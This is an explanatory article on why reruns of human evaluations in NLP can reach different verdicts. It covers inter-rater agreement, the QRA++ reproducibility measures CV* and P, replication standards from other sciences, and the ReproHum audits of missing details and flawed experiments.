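# Rerunning human evaluations in NLP with new raters

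## What a human evaluation is and why a rerun can differ

In natural language processing (NLP), a human evaluation is a study in which people judge text that computer systems have produced. These systems translate, summarise, answer questions and hold conversations. Many of these tasks have no single correct output. Two good summaries of the same article, for example, may have almost no phrases in common. Researchers therefore regard readers' judgements as the best test they have, and the main claim of a paper introducing a new system often depends on them. Since 2021, several groups have repeated published evaluations with new people to see whether the same systems come out ahead. The ReproHum project set out to coordinate more than fifty such repeats across many laboratories.

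Yao and colleagues (2022) ran a typical human evaluation. They built a system that reads part of a children's story and writes a question about it, together with the answer, and they compared it with a baseline system and with reference questions and answers. Five people, called raters, scored each question-answer pair for readability in a spreadsheet, using whole numbers from 1 to 5. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) lists the averages as 4.71 for the new system, 4.08 for the baseline and 4.95 for the reference pairs. The new system therefore scored above the baseline and slightly below the reference. Each such finding, that A scored above, below or level with B, is a pairwise ranking, which readers usually remember longer than the averages.

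The five raters form a panel, which researchers recruit from a population called the rater pool. Each question-answer pair is an item. Readability is the quality criterion, the property that raters judge.

Panels of this size are normal. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent conference papers on systems that write longer texts. Among the papers that gave the numbers, the median evaluation had three raters and 170 items. Of the papers that described their raters, half used people described as domain experts, 31% used students, and 13% used the papers' own authors. No paper included a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many judgements are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

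### Direct and relative rating

In direct rating, raters score each output on its own. The storybook study used a five-point scale for this; other studies use a slider from 0 to 100, or a plain yes or no. In relative rating, raters see several outputs together and choose between them or rank them. Bai and colleagues (2021), for example, showed raters four summaries of the same text and asked for the best and the worst. A system's score was the share of times raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. This score depends on which other systems are in the comparison, since adding a strong one would lower the scores of the rest.

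Relative rating may be more consistent than direct rating. According to *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), a 2010 study by Belz and Kow compared preference judgements with a standard rating scale on two kinds of text. The preference judgements were more sensitive to differences between systems and varied less from person to person. However, Mei and colleagues found pairwise comparison in only 22% of the papers they examined, and most of the rest used some form of direct rating.

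The survey names two common families of criteria. Fluency or readability concerns the language of a text, while accuracy, adequacy or correctness concerns its content relative to the input. Researchers turn these criteria into questions for raters. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), three crowdworkers scored each output on a six-point scale. The question for "informativeness" asked whether the output gave all the useful information from the input, but didn't specify which information counted as useful.

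Researchers also have to turn many judgements into one score. August and colleagues (2022) had two raters check computer-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. Based on the same judgements, one system's error rate is 16% if a definition counts as wrong only when both raters object, and 38% if one objection is enough. The three systems rank in the same order under either rule, but anyone repeating the study needs to know which rule produced the published number.

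### Inter-rater agreement

Most papers that check the quality of their ratings measure inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters within one study gave the same judgements. The obvious measure, the percentage of items on which two raters match, can be very misleading. Artstein describes a task in which raters search a text of over 19,000 words and symbols for about 200 that belong to a rare category. Two raters who each marked a completely different 200 would still agree on 98% of the text, despite agreeing on none of the items that either had marked as belonging to the category.

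Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by asking how much of the agreement goes beyond chance. Write A for the observed agreement and E for the agreement to be expected if each rater kept the same habits (marking 1% of the text, say) but applied them at random. Then

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E).

The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In Artstein's example E is also about 98%, so kappa is very slightly below zero. In a less extreme case from Mei and colleagues' own work, their assistants matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions about the papers, but kappa was only 0.51 because chance alone would have produced a match on about 60% of the questions.

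Alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It compares the average disagreement between ratings of the same item with the average disagreement between ratings drawn from anywhere in the data. On a numerical scale it commonly squares the distance, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own distribution of ratings, whereas alpha pools the ratings, as if the raters were interchangeable.

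It is less clear what counts as a good agreement value. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (*Cross-replication Reliability*, 2021) note that journals typically ask for at least 0.6, following a 1977 scale that calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Amidei, Piwek and Willis (*Agreement is overrated*) found across 135 papers that ratings of computer-written text mostly fail to meet such thresholds. Artstein and Poesio (*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*) recommend coefficients that give more weight to large disagreements, but concede that these make the value even harder to interpret. James (*Counting on Consensus*, 2026) adds that the problem has grown as raters have moved from sorting items into categories to marking passages and giving subjective scores.

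Low agreement between raters can have several causes. The task may be badly defined, readers may have different tastes, or, as *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) points out, there may be no reliable difference between the texts for raters to notice. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) warn against eliminating differences in taste, since a field that rewards agreement above all may end up rewarding text that is less like natural human language.

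### Repeatability and reproducibility

Researchers have used several terms for repeating an evaluation, often with conflicting meanings. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists eight, including "replicability" and "robustness". To resolve this, it borrows definitions from metrology, the science of measurement. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) then applies those definitions directly to language systems.

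The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, defines precision as how close repeated measurements of the same or similar objects are to one another under stated conditions. It defines repeatability as precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place all stay the same and little time passes. It defines reproducibility as precision when some of these change, and whoever reports it should say which changed and which did not.

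The raters in a human evaluation are its operators, so a strict test of repeatability would bring the same raters back to judge the same items again. This would mostly measure how consistent they are with themselves. The reruns covered here keep the outputs and the question but recruit new raters, so they test reproducibility. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) sets out measures for several types of result, including CV* for how far apart the scores are and P for the share of pairwise rankings that hold in both studies.

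Belz lists the properties of an experiment that should determine its outcome, including the number of raters, their type, their expertise and the exact wording of the question. The list does not include the raters' identities. If a new panel of the same size and type reaches a different verdict, Belz counts that as a possible problem with the evaluation, whereas a difference is to be expected if the listed properties have changed. This seems the right standard for a published claim, because researchers who write that system A is better than system B don't just mean that five particular people preferred it.

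"Repeatable" also has an older sense that is unrelated to precision. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) call an experiment "repeatable" if other people could carry it out again with an identical design, which depends largely on whether the details are available. This sense matters for audits of published papers.

Precision also differs from accuracy, which is closeness to the true value, so two panels of raters can agree and both be wrong. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of translation ratings, notes that a design it recommends for making the ranking of systems more stable could still move the ranking away from the true one.

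### Why a second panel may reach another verdict

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, trace differing results from identical experiments to two broad sources: variation between samples of items or raters, and poor experimental practice. A rerun on the same outputs holds the items fixed. This makes the comparison cleaner, but if the original items happened to favor the system being tested, the rerun will have the same bias. Any remaining differences come from the raters, the question or the conduct of the two studies.

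The simplest reason a rerun can differ is chance. Suppose 60% of the people in a rater pool would prefer system A, however many outputs they read, and the rest would prefer system B. A random panel of three will have a majority for B about 35% of the time, and two such panels will disagree in 46% of cases, even though nobody has made a mistake. With 25 raters, the chance of a majority for B falls to about 15%. More items would not help in this example, because each rater's leaning stays the same from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about statistical tests. Studies usually collect three to five ratings per item, and earlier methods for working out how many are enough treated each item's ratings as independent of all the others. Since most raters judge many items, this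 overstates the amount of independent evidence and makes a difference between two systems look more certain than it is.

The new raters may also come from a different population. Wong and colleagues studied this with four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest. The videos, platform and rating form were the same everywhere. For the label "contemplation", kappa was 0.75 among raters in Kuala Lumpur, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.05 in Mexico City. The size of the effect may differ for text, but the study shows that the rater pool alone can change the result. Larger panels would measure such a difference more precisely but would not remove it. A team rerunning an evaluation often cannot match the original pool. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues read, 65% did not report the recruitment platform.

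A rerun can also differ because raters interpret the question differently. The storybook study defined readability as correct grammar and clear language, which leaves raters to decide how to score a sentence that is grammatical but unclear. One panel may mostly mark down bad grammar and another mostly unclear language, which can reverse the ranking if the systems differ in these respects. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty, the part of measurement uncertainty that arises because any definition contains only so much detail. It sets a minimum for the total uncertainty, which only a fuller definition can lower. Only around half of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample included the guidelines that told raters how to judge.

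Finally, researchers may have made mistakes in the original study or the rerun. When Belz and colleagues prepared published experiments for repetition for their 2023 review, they found reporting mistakes, errors in scripts and cases where researchers had intervened by hand while an experiment was running. The team doing the rerun can also make mistakes, because it has to reconstruct the procedure from incomplete descriptions. In the later ReproHum reruns, the laboratories had to agree on their own solutions where the original was unclear.

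A single failed rerun is usually not enough to tell which of these causes was responsible. Chance differences should shrink as panels grow. Differences between populations should persist, while panels drawn from the same population should agree with each other. Clearer wording should remove differences in how raters interpret the question. A botched study's results should differ from those of several sound ones.

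### What agreement inside one panel leaves open

Belz and colleagues write in their 2023 review that inter-rater agreement "falls far short" of establishing that a repeat would produce similar results. Even if three raters agree closely, a new group of three might give different ratings.

In Wong and colleagues' data, the level of agreement within each city did not show whether raters from different cities would agree with each other. On the label "contentment", kappa was 0.45 among raters in Mexico City and 0.64 among raters in Kuala Lumpur, both respectable for a judgement of emotion. Wong and colleagues also calculated a version of kappa that only compares raters from one city with raters from the other. It was −0.03, so there was no agreement between the two groups beyond chance. On "sadness", Mexico City and Budapest each had a kappa of about 0.52, and agreement between them was nearly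 as high, at 0.47.

An agreement coefficient reflects only the raters who went into it. Students who share an office, or crowdworkers from one region, may agree because they share a background. Researchers can also train a panel until its members apply the same rule, and a panel with other training might apply a different rule just as consistently. Wong and colleagues show that agreement between two panels approximately equals the geometric mean of the agreement inside each panel, multiplied by the correlation between the average scores that the two rater pools would give each item if there were no rating noise. Because that correlation can be at most 1, agreement inside the panels limits how high agreement between them can be, but does not guarantee any minimum.

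The same relation explains why a rerun can succeed despite low agreement. Systems are ranked by their average scores, which can carry a signal even when individual judgements are noisy. On "awe", kappa was only 0.12 in both Mexico City and Budapest, and 0.08 between them. After correction for the noise within each city, the two sets of scores corresponded fairly well, at 0.69 on a scale where 1 is a perfect replication. Text ratings showed a similar pattern in *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), a rerun of an evaluation of fact-checking explanations. Alpha was 0.26 among the original raters and 0.35 among the new ones, both well short of the 0.6 that journals typically ask for. The results of the two studies still correlated at about 0.52, which the paper interprets as reproducing the first panel's general preferences, though a correlation of that size leaves plenty of room for differences.

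### What else rests on human ratings

If a human evaluation can't be reproduced, the damage can extend beyond the paper that reported it. Most NLP research relies on automatic metrics, which are formulas or programs that score outputs without human raters, because they are fast and cheap. Researchers justify a metric by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. Once they have accepted it, others use it in papers that involve no raters, and any chance peculiarities of the original panel affect those results too.

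LLM judges, large language models that rate outputs in place of people, depend on human ratings in the same way. Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read in full used one. At EMNLP, one of the main conferences, the share of papers that had both people and an LLM judge rate the same criteria rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Such a comparison measures how well the judge matches one panel of raters. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how carefully these papers documented their human ratings, even though the ratings were now also the standard for assessing the LLM judge.

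Researchers have begun to use LLM judges to check human evaluations, as well as the reverse. When two reruns of one study contradicted each other, Belz and colleagues asked LLM judges to rate the same outputs and noted which rerun their ratings supported. They cautioned that the raters in the other rerun might have done nothing wrong and that their result could simply be a statistical outlier.

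## How agreement between two studies is measured

Teams that rerun evaluations have usually reported only whether they reproduced the original result, each by its own, often unstated, standard. Belz designed QRA++ (quantified reproducibility assessment) to replace these yes-or-no verdicts with numbers that are comparable across reruns. The method treats all studies of the same outputs equally, so if two reruns disagree, the calculation includes both of them and the original, and nobody has to decide which one is correct.

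### Four types of result

QRA++ sorts the results of an evaluation into four types and has a separate measure for each.

| Type of result | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | One system's average readability | CV* |
| Set of scores | The average readability of every system in the study | Correlation |
| Labels | "Contains an error", attached to individual definitions | Kappa or alpha |
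| Findings | System A scored above system B | P |

A correlation shows whether the systems that scored high in one study also scored high in the other. Pearson's r is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −1 when the line falls. Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau compares the systems in pairs. If there are no ties, it equals the share of pairs ranked in the same order in both studies minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Kendall's W measures agreement among three or more studies at once.

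For labels, Belz uses the coefficients of inter-rater agreement, treating each study as one rater. This requires the individual judgements, which the organisers of the 2025 ReproNLP round could not always get for the original studies, so they reported only the other three types of result.

Belz advises calculating the measures for each quality criterion separately. Gabriel and colleagues (2022), for example, had raters judge computer-written reactions to news headlines. A rerun came fairly close to the original results on whether the texts were socially and politically acceptable, with an average CV* of 10 and two of three rankings unchanged. On overall quality, the average CV* was 45 and all three rankings changed. Averaging the two criteria gives a CV* of 28 and a P of one third, but these averages don't describe the results for either criterion.

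### CV*

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a set of measurements divided by their mean. It has no units, so it allows comparisons between, say, a five-point scale and a slider from 0 to 100. Standard deviations from very few measurements tend to come out too low, and most comparisons in NLP involve only two to four studies. CV* therefore includes two corrections:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

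Here n is the number of studies, m is the mean of the scores, and s* is the ordinary sample standard deviation divided by a correction factor, which is 0.798 for two studies and 0.886 for three. Before calculating m and s*, Belz subtracts the lowest possible score from each score, so a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0 to 4. Without this step, the same disagreement would look smaller on a scale that starts at 1 than on one that starts at 0.

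In the storybook study by Yao and colleagues, for example, raters gave the new system an average readability of 4.71, and the five raters in the 2025 rerun gave it 3.85. Shifting the scale to start at zero makes the scores 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28. Their standard deviation is 0.61, which the correction factor raises to 0.76. Multiplying by 1 + 1/8 gives 0.86, and dividing by 3.28 gives 0.26, or a CV* of 26. With two studies, the corrected standard deviation almost exactly equals the gap between the scores (also 0.86 here), so CV* is in effect the gap as a percentage of the mean.

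| | Original | Rerun | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| Baseline | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |
| Reference pairs | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |

### P

To calculate P, the share of pairwise rankings upheld, write x for the scores in one study and y for the scores in the other. For each pair of systems A and B, count 1 if

sign(x_A − x_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)

and 0 if not, where the sign is plus, minus or zero. P is the total divided by the number of pairs. With three or more studies, P is the average over every pair of studies.

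In the storybook study all three rankings held in the rerun, so P is 1. Pearson's r is 0.99.

CV* is much less favourable because the new panel scored everything between 0.57 and 0.94 points lower. The new system's lead over the baseline hardly changed, from 0.63 points originally to 0.71 in the rerun. Readers can therefore ignore the lower scoring when judging which system is better, but not when comparing a 4.71 in one paper with a 4.5 in another.

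With some forms of relative rating, a panel cannot mark every system down. Under the best-minus-worst scoring that Bai and colleagues used, for example, the scores of all the systems add up to zero. A low CV* in such a study is therefore partly due to the scale.

### What counts as a good value

Belz and colleagues call a CV* of up to about 10 good, between about 10 and 30 medium, and above that poor. Belz's description of QRA++, from the same year, puts the limit for "good" at about 12 for human evaluations and 1 for automatic metrics, if the outputs and the listed properties of the experiment are identical. Both sets of limits are based on the values from reruns up to then. Other fields normally base their limits on observed values too. According to *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, typical values in bioscience range from under 10% for enzyme assays to over 300% for measurements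 of virus concentration, and NLP would have to establish its own ranges over time.

"Good" therefore means good compared with other reruns, and the cutoffs of 10 and 30 are not based on the risk that a conclusion will change. On a five-point scale with a shifted mean of 3, a CV* of 8 corresponds to a movement of 0.24 points. That is harmless if the systems are a full point apart, but in the original storybook study the reference pairs led the new system by just 0.24 points.

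A CV* from a single rerun is also imprecise. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* recommends at least three measurements, and treats a value from two as a description of those two scores only. By Belz's formula, the standard error of a deviation estimated from two studies is about 70% of the deviation itself. For the new storybook system, the deviation is 0.76 with a standard error of 0.54, which is too imprecise to separate medium from poor.

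### Weaknesses of the measures

CV* depends on whether researchers report the percentage of outputs that meet a criterion or the percentage that don't, even though the judgements are the same. In the study of scientific definitions by August and colleagues, both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions, compared with 57% in the rerun, which gives a CV* of 112. Reporting the remaining definitions instead would have given 84% and 43%, and a CV* of 64.

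The problem with P is that chance alone produces fairly high values. If the new raters' scores were pure noise without ties, each pair of systems would have an even chance of coming out in the original order, so P would average 0.5. With two systems, there is only one pair, so P can only be 0 or 1, and noise would give a P of 1 half the time. Noise would reproduce the full ranking one time in six with three systems, but only one time in 720 with six, so a P of 1 is much stronger evidence with six systems. For studies with few systems, P is informative only when researchers pool it over many reruns.

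Ties cause further trouble. If a definition counts as wrong when even one rater objects, the three systems in August and colleagues' study had error rates of 38%, 52% and 86%, but all three had a rate of 78% in the rerun. P is 0, the same value as for the headline study, where the new panel reversed every ranking for overall quality. P therefore doesn't distinguish a panel that saw no difference between the systems from one that saw the opposite difference. Correlations don't help with ties either, since they are undefined when all the scores in one study are equal.

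P also ignores the size of a difference, so a lead of 0.03 counts as much as a lead of 3. Gu and colleagues (2022) had four raters rank summaries from two systems, MemSum and NeuSum, as first or second. MemSum had the better average rank, 1.38 against 1.57. MemSum was also ahead in one rerun, with 1.27 against 1.33. In the other, NeuSum was ahead, with 1.46 against 1.49. A few different choices by the raters would have erased that lead, but P between this rerun and the original is 0.

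By CV*, where lower values mean closer results, the rerun that disagreed on the winner is closer to the original. CV* averages 23 between those two studies, and 43 between the original and the rerun that agreed on the winner. Ties probably explain the difference. Raters could place both summaries first if they were identical, and the average ranks imply that the agreeing panel did so for about 40% of items, compared with about 5% in the other two studies. These ties moved both systems' average ranks closer to 1 without changing their order.

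Correlations can mislead when one system scores very differently from the rest. Reif and colleagues (2022) tested six ways of rewriting a sentence in another style, and a rerun upheld only 6 of the 15 pairwise rankings for how well they preserved meaning. The system that originally scored highest came last. Spearman's rho was −0.20, but Pearson's r was still positive, at 0.32, because one system had scored more than 15 points below all the others in the original study and scored low again in the rerun. Without that system, r would also be negative.

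Despite these weaknesses, the measures show less agreement when experiments differ more, as expected. Belz applied them to eight runs of an automatic evaluation of 11 essay-scoring systems. For the four runs with the same test data and random seed, the average CV* was 8.7 and P was 0.71. For the four runs in which these differed, CV* was 14.9 and P was 0.56, not far above chance. Belz and colleagues report that they have never seen an excellent CV* together with very poor correlations and P, though this could happen if the systems' scores were close enough together.

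Neither CV* nor P takes account of statistical significance, which is their most serious gap. Both use only the average scores, regardless of how many people produced them. If the original study had too few judgements to distinguish system A from system B, a reversal in the rerun is unsurprising, and an upheld ranking may be due to chance. Belz's definition of a finding includes statements such as "system A is significantly better than system B", but P takes into account only which score was higher.

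### How other sciences define a successful replication

Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine have argued about how to measure agreement for longer than those in NLP. In *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025) found 50 measures, including the earlier version of QRA++, and concluded that none is best overall because each suits a different question. They also examined 49 papers on large replication projects, of which 32 compared statistical significance and 35 compared effect sizes. In a human evaluation, the effect size would be how far one system scores above another.

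The choice of measure can greatly change the result. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers and applied 13 definitions of success. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the definition. The highest figure came from pooling the original data with the new data, which is a generous test because every original result was positive.

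The most familiar definition requires a statistically significant difference in the same direction as the original. By this standard, 49% of the papers Tyner and colleagues examined replicated. Another 40% produced no significant effect, and 10% produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. In human evaluations, these categories would distinguish a panel that reversed a ranking from one that found no significant difference between the systems. The definition would also exclude original rankings that were not significant. But a small rerun can miss significance even when it finds exactly the same lead as the original, and many NLP panels are very small.

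Significance is also the wrong test for a claim that two systems are equally good, since a study with very few raters would almost always find no significant difference and so appear to confirm the claim. Heyard and colleagues list equivalence testing for such cases. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test whether the true difference is smaller than that. Papers that describe a system as equal to human writers would need this kind of test.

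Researchers can also compare the sizes of the two effects. They can check whether the original effect falls inside the rerun's 95% confidence interval, or whether the rerun's effect falls inside a prediction interval, which allows for sampling error in both studies. For the storybook study, they would compare leads of 0.63 and 0.71, and this comparison is closer to what readers care about than CV* or P. However, if the original study is noisy, the prediction interval is wide and almost any rerun's effect will fall inside it. Tyner and colleagues note that this test can count a replication as successful even when its effect is near zero or reversed.

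Simonsohn's test in *Small telescopes* (2015) deals with noisy studies more directly. Researchers calculate the true effect size that would have given the original study a 33% chance of a significant result. The replication fails only if its effect is significantly smaller than that, which means the original study was too small to detect the effect. As Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada, a non-significant result is not enough to count as a failed replication.

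Suppose an original evaluation collected 100 choices between systems A and B, treated as independent for simplicity. It would have had a 33% chance of a significant result if about 58% of all possible choices favoured A. A rerun fails the test if its share of choices for A is significantly below that 58%. If the rerun's choices split evenly, the result is inconclusive with 100 choices but a clear failure with 300. A rerun of the same size as the original can fail only if B comes out ahead. This makes the test less useful in NLP, where reruns usually copy the original design. In the 2025 ReproNLP round, every rerun had the same number of raters as the original wherever the original number was known.

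All of these tests need more than average scores. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* describes a version for cases where the standard calculation is impractical. Researchers repeatedly draw samples from the data to build confidence intervals. For human evaluations, they could draw all of a rater's scores together to account for that rater's leanings, but this would require the individual ratings from the original study. The team that reran Reif and colleagues' evaluation didn't even have the averages, and estimated them by counting pixels in a bar chart.

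## Audits of whether published evaluations can be rerun at all

To rerun an evaluation, a team needs the outputs that the original raters judged, the questions they answered and a description of those raters. Few papers supply all of this. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report that the ReproHum project obtained the details it needed for only 13% of the papers that were candidates for a rerun.

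### The search for studies

ReproHum had planned a controlled experiment in which two laboratories would repeat each of a set of evaluations with new raters. Later rounds would also change the number of raters or the difficulty of the task. Comparing the rounds would show which features make results more stable, provided the starting set contained a good mix of those features.

In July 2022 the team searched papers published since 2018 at the ACL conference and in the journal TACL, two of the field's main venues, for the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". It excluded 61 of the 177 matches, mostly because they reported no new human evaluation of system outputs. It also excluded studies that would have required paying raters more than about $2,000 in total, following people over a long period, or recruiting highly specialised raters such as doctors.

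Fewer than 5% of the 116 remaining papers gave enough public information to repeat their evaluations, so the team emailed each paper's authors up to three times.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 |
| Contained a suitable human evaluation | 116 |
| Author replied | 45 |
| Author supplied enough to continue | 20 |
| Team obtained every detail it needed | 15 |

The 13% is the last 15 of the 116 papers. Among the authors who replied, 16 could not send the outputs or the rating form, most often because they had left the post, usually as a graduate student, and the files were gone. Another eight stopped answering. The remaining 20 papers contained 28 experiments, and the team had to ask the authors more questions about all but two of them. The figure measures what a persistent outsider can obtain. The share of evaluations with surviving records could be higher, since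 some of the 71 authors who never replied may well have had complete records.

### What papers leave out

In a companion review, Belz and colleagues checked the 5% estimate on a fresh sample, using only public information. They drew 20 papers at random from 631, now including papers from the EMNLP conference. One paper supplied both the outputs and the rating form, and three more supplied one or the other. One in twenty is compatible with a true share of up to about 25%, but the larger sample had given a similar result. They estimate that about 20% of evaluations are repeatable with authors' help. This is higher than 13% because it roughly corresponds to the 20 papers in the larger sample that came with the basic materials, including five that still lacked some detail.

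The random sample contained 26 experiments. The table shows how many of them had a clear answer on each point, alongside the same counts for the 28 experiments whose authors had helped.

| Detail | Public information only (of 26) | With authors' help (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality criterion | 26 | 28 |
| Total number of items | 22 | 26 |
| Type of rater | 14 | 26 |
| Total number of raters | 14 | 23 |
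| Definitions shown to raters | 5 | 25 |
| Instructions to raters | 3 | 23 |
| Training of raters | 1 | 24 |

A clear "no" counts as an answer here. After the authors replied, none of the 28 experiments had a confirmed training session, and 15 had given raters no instructions beyond the basics. So when a paper doesn't mention training, there was most likely none.

More recent surveys suggest that reporting has improved unevenly. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a large language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set of 72 tasks, the model matched the agreed human answers about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two human readers matched each other. Papers gave some information on recruitment for about 90% of tasks and the number of items for 86%, but they provided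 guidelines that readers could consult for only 34%, the raters' language proficiency for 24% and anything about training for 19%. Tasks that evaluated a model had consistently poorer documentation than tasks that built a dataset, even though a paper's main claim may depend on the evaluation. These rates are probably optimistic, since the search favoured papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract.

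Mei and colleagues read their 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand, checking each for 20 details. The median paper reported seven, even though they gave credit for any information, however vague. They would have expected 15 or 16 in most studies. The number of raters was missing from 23% of these papers and unclear in about half of ReproHum's 116 older papers. The two teams may have counted slightly differently, but a gap this large probably reflects some real progress.

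Researchers describe their own reporting as more complete than audits suggest. Thomson and colleagues ran a survey in 2022 and again in 2024, with 149 respondents each time. In 2024, 99 respondents said they always or frequently publish full details of their human evaluations, including the rating form and the instructions. This is hard to reconcile with an audit that found the form and the outputs for one paper in twenty. People who care about reproducibility may have been more willing to answer the survey, and authors may count less as "full details" than someone attempting a rerun would. Respondents also seem to overstate how often they run human evaluations. Of the 108 who had run one in the past five years, 60% said they always or frequently do so when they report automatic metrics, but Thomson and colleagues cite a review of recent ACL papers in which only 21 of the 115 papers with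 any evaluation included a human one.

Of the 36 respondents who had tried to repeat a human evaluation, their own or someone else's, 26 had trouble getting full details of the design and 22 could not recreate some of the conditions. ReproHum described the same obstacles.

### Flaws in the selected studies

ReproHum chose six experiments from the 20 with complete details, and the team found problems in five while preparing them. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) later reported at least one flaw in each of the six. It kept the original papers anonymous and described most of the cases as if the task had been judging summaries of basketball games.

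One flaw was in a script that prepared texts for crowdworkers to compare. It loaded the second system's outputs twice and never loaded the third's, so anyone who used it would publish a score for system 3 that was based on system 2's outputs. Even if system 3 were by far the worst, the two would appear roughly level. The original authors said they had introduced the mistake after the experiment, while documenting their code for release, so it should not have affected their published ranking, but a rerun with the released script would not have repeated their experiment.

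Another coding error was in the analysis script. Raters had marked every factual error in a text, but the script kept only the last one in each sentence. If system A made one error in each of ten sentences and system B made three in each of six, the script would count 10 errors for A and only 6 of B's 18, so B would wrongly appear more accurate.

Several studies dropped raters or ratings without a sound rule. Researchers sometimes have good reason to exclude a rater, for example if someone has clicked at random, but they should set the rule before they see the data. In one study, researchers excluded people whose answers seemed too far from what the researchers expected, without clearly recording what counted as too far. If they expected their own system to win, this check would tend to remove the raters who disagreed. In another study, researchers kept the full ratings of only one rater,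 whom they considered the most experienced, so the result depended heavily on one person's taste.

A fixed rule for excluding scores can also distort results. In a seventh study, outside ReproHum's six, four raters scored each item, and the researchers dropped any score more than one typical deviation from the median. The usual cutoff is three. Thomson and colleagues give the example of a sentence with fluency scores of 2, 2, 0 and 1, which average 1.25. The rule removes the 0 and raises the average to 1.67. A competing sentence with scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1 would lose nothing and stay at 1.5, so the rule would reverse their ranking. The rule also inflates inter-rater agreement, because it removes the scores that differ most from the others.

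Other papers reported numbers that did not match their data. One stated that raters had judged outputs for 50 inputs in each of two conditions, but the files contained only 25 for each. Halving the number of items makes the standard error of an average about 1.4 times as large. A lead that looks like two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for significance, would be only 1.4 and could easily be due to chance. Belz and colleagues also found mistakes in published scores that made systems look better or worse than they were, which can change a ranking.

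All six experiments had flaws, which is striking, but the sample is tiny. Even if ReproHum had picked the experiments at random, the result would only imply that more than about 60% of such experiments have some flaw. Some flaws do not affect a ranking, such as one paper's publication of crowdworkers' identification codes. Thomson and colleagues do not give corrected rankings, so it is unclear how many of the published verdicts were wrong.

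Reviewers are unlikely to catch such mistakes. Reiter, in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, writes that they usually can't see the code, try out the rating form or check the results against the data, and have little time to do so. In medicine, Carlisle, whose work Thomson and colleagues cite, found flaws in 44% of the trials submitted to an anaesthesia journal when individual patients' data were available, and in 2% when they were not. If the two groups of trials were otherwise similar, anyone who had only the paper would have missed most of the flaws.

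### Why ReproHum changed its design

ReproHum's laboratories could either spend money repeating the flawed experiments exactly or correct the flaws, in which case each correction would make a study differ from its original in a different way. Gaps in the documentation caused the same difficulty, because each paper lacked different details. Belz and colleagues considered starting again with three or four times as many papers, but the correspondence had already taken too much work. They also considered designing new evaluations from scratch, but these might not have resembled the ones NLP researchers run.

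They decided to standardise each study, correct it where necessary, and have it rerun twice. The main comparison is between the two new studies, which follow the same procedure. This is a cleaner test of whether a type of evaluation gives stable results, but a weaker test of the published claim, since the reruns can agree with each other without showing whether the original differed because of its raters or a bug.

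### Proposed fixes

Researchers have proposed a remedy for nearly every problem in these audits.

| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Missing details | A standard datasheet |
| Exclusion rules made up afterwards | Preregistration |
| Raters entering scores wrongly | A pilot study, and menus instead of free text |
| Wrong outputs loaded | An automatic check that the outputs differ, and a second person to read the code |
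| Numbers copied wrongly | Scripts that produce the tables directly |

The datasheet is HEDS, the Human Evaluation Datasheet. In *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*, Shimorina and Belz (2022) present a version with 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more for each quality criterion, so a study with three criteria requires 80 answers. Teams in an early round of coordinated reruns filled in the first version, and the organisers found it easy to see where an original study and its rerun differed. The teams found most questions straightforward but the whole form a considerable burden. Researchers also have little incentive to complete it, because most of the benefit goes to whoever repeats their work. In *HEDS 3.0*, Belz and Thomson (2025) split up questions that asked for several things at once and added an interactive form. They report that completing the datasheet takes substantially less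 effort with practice, but they don't report measurements of whether studies with a datasheet reproduce better.

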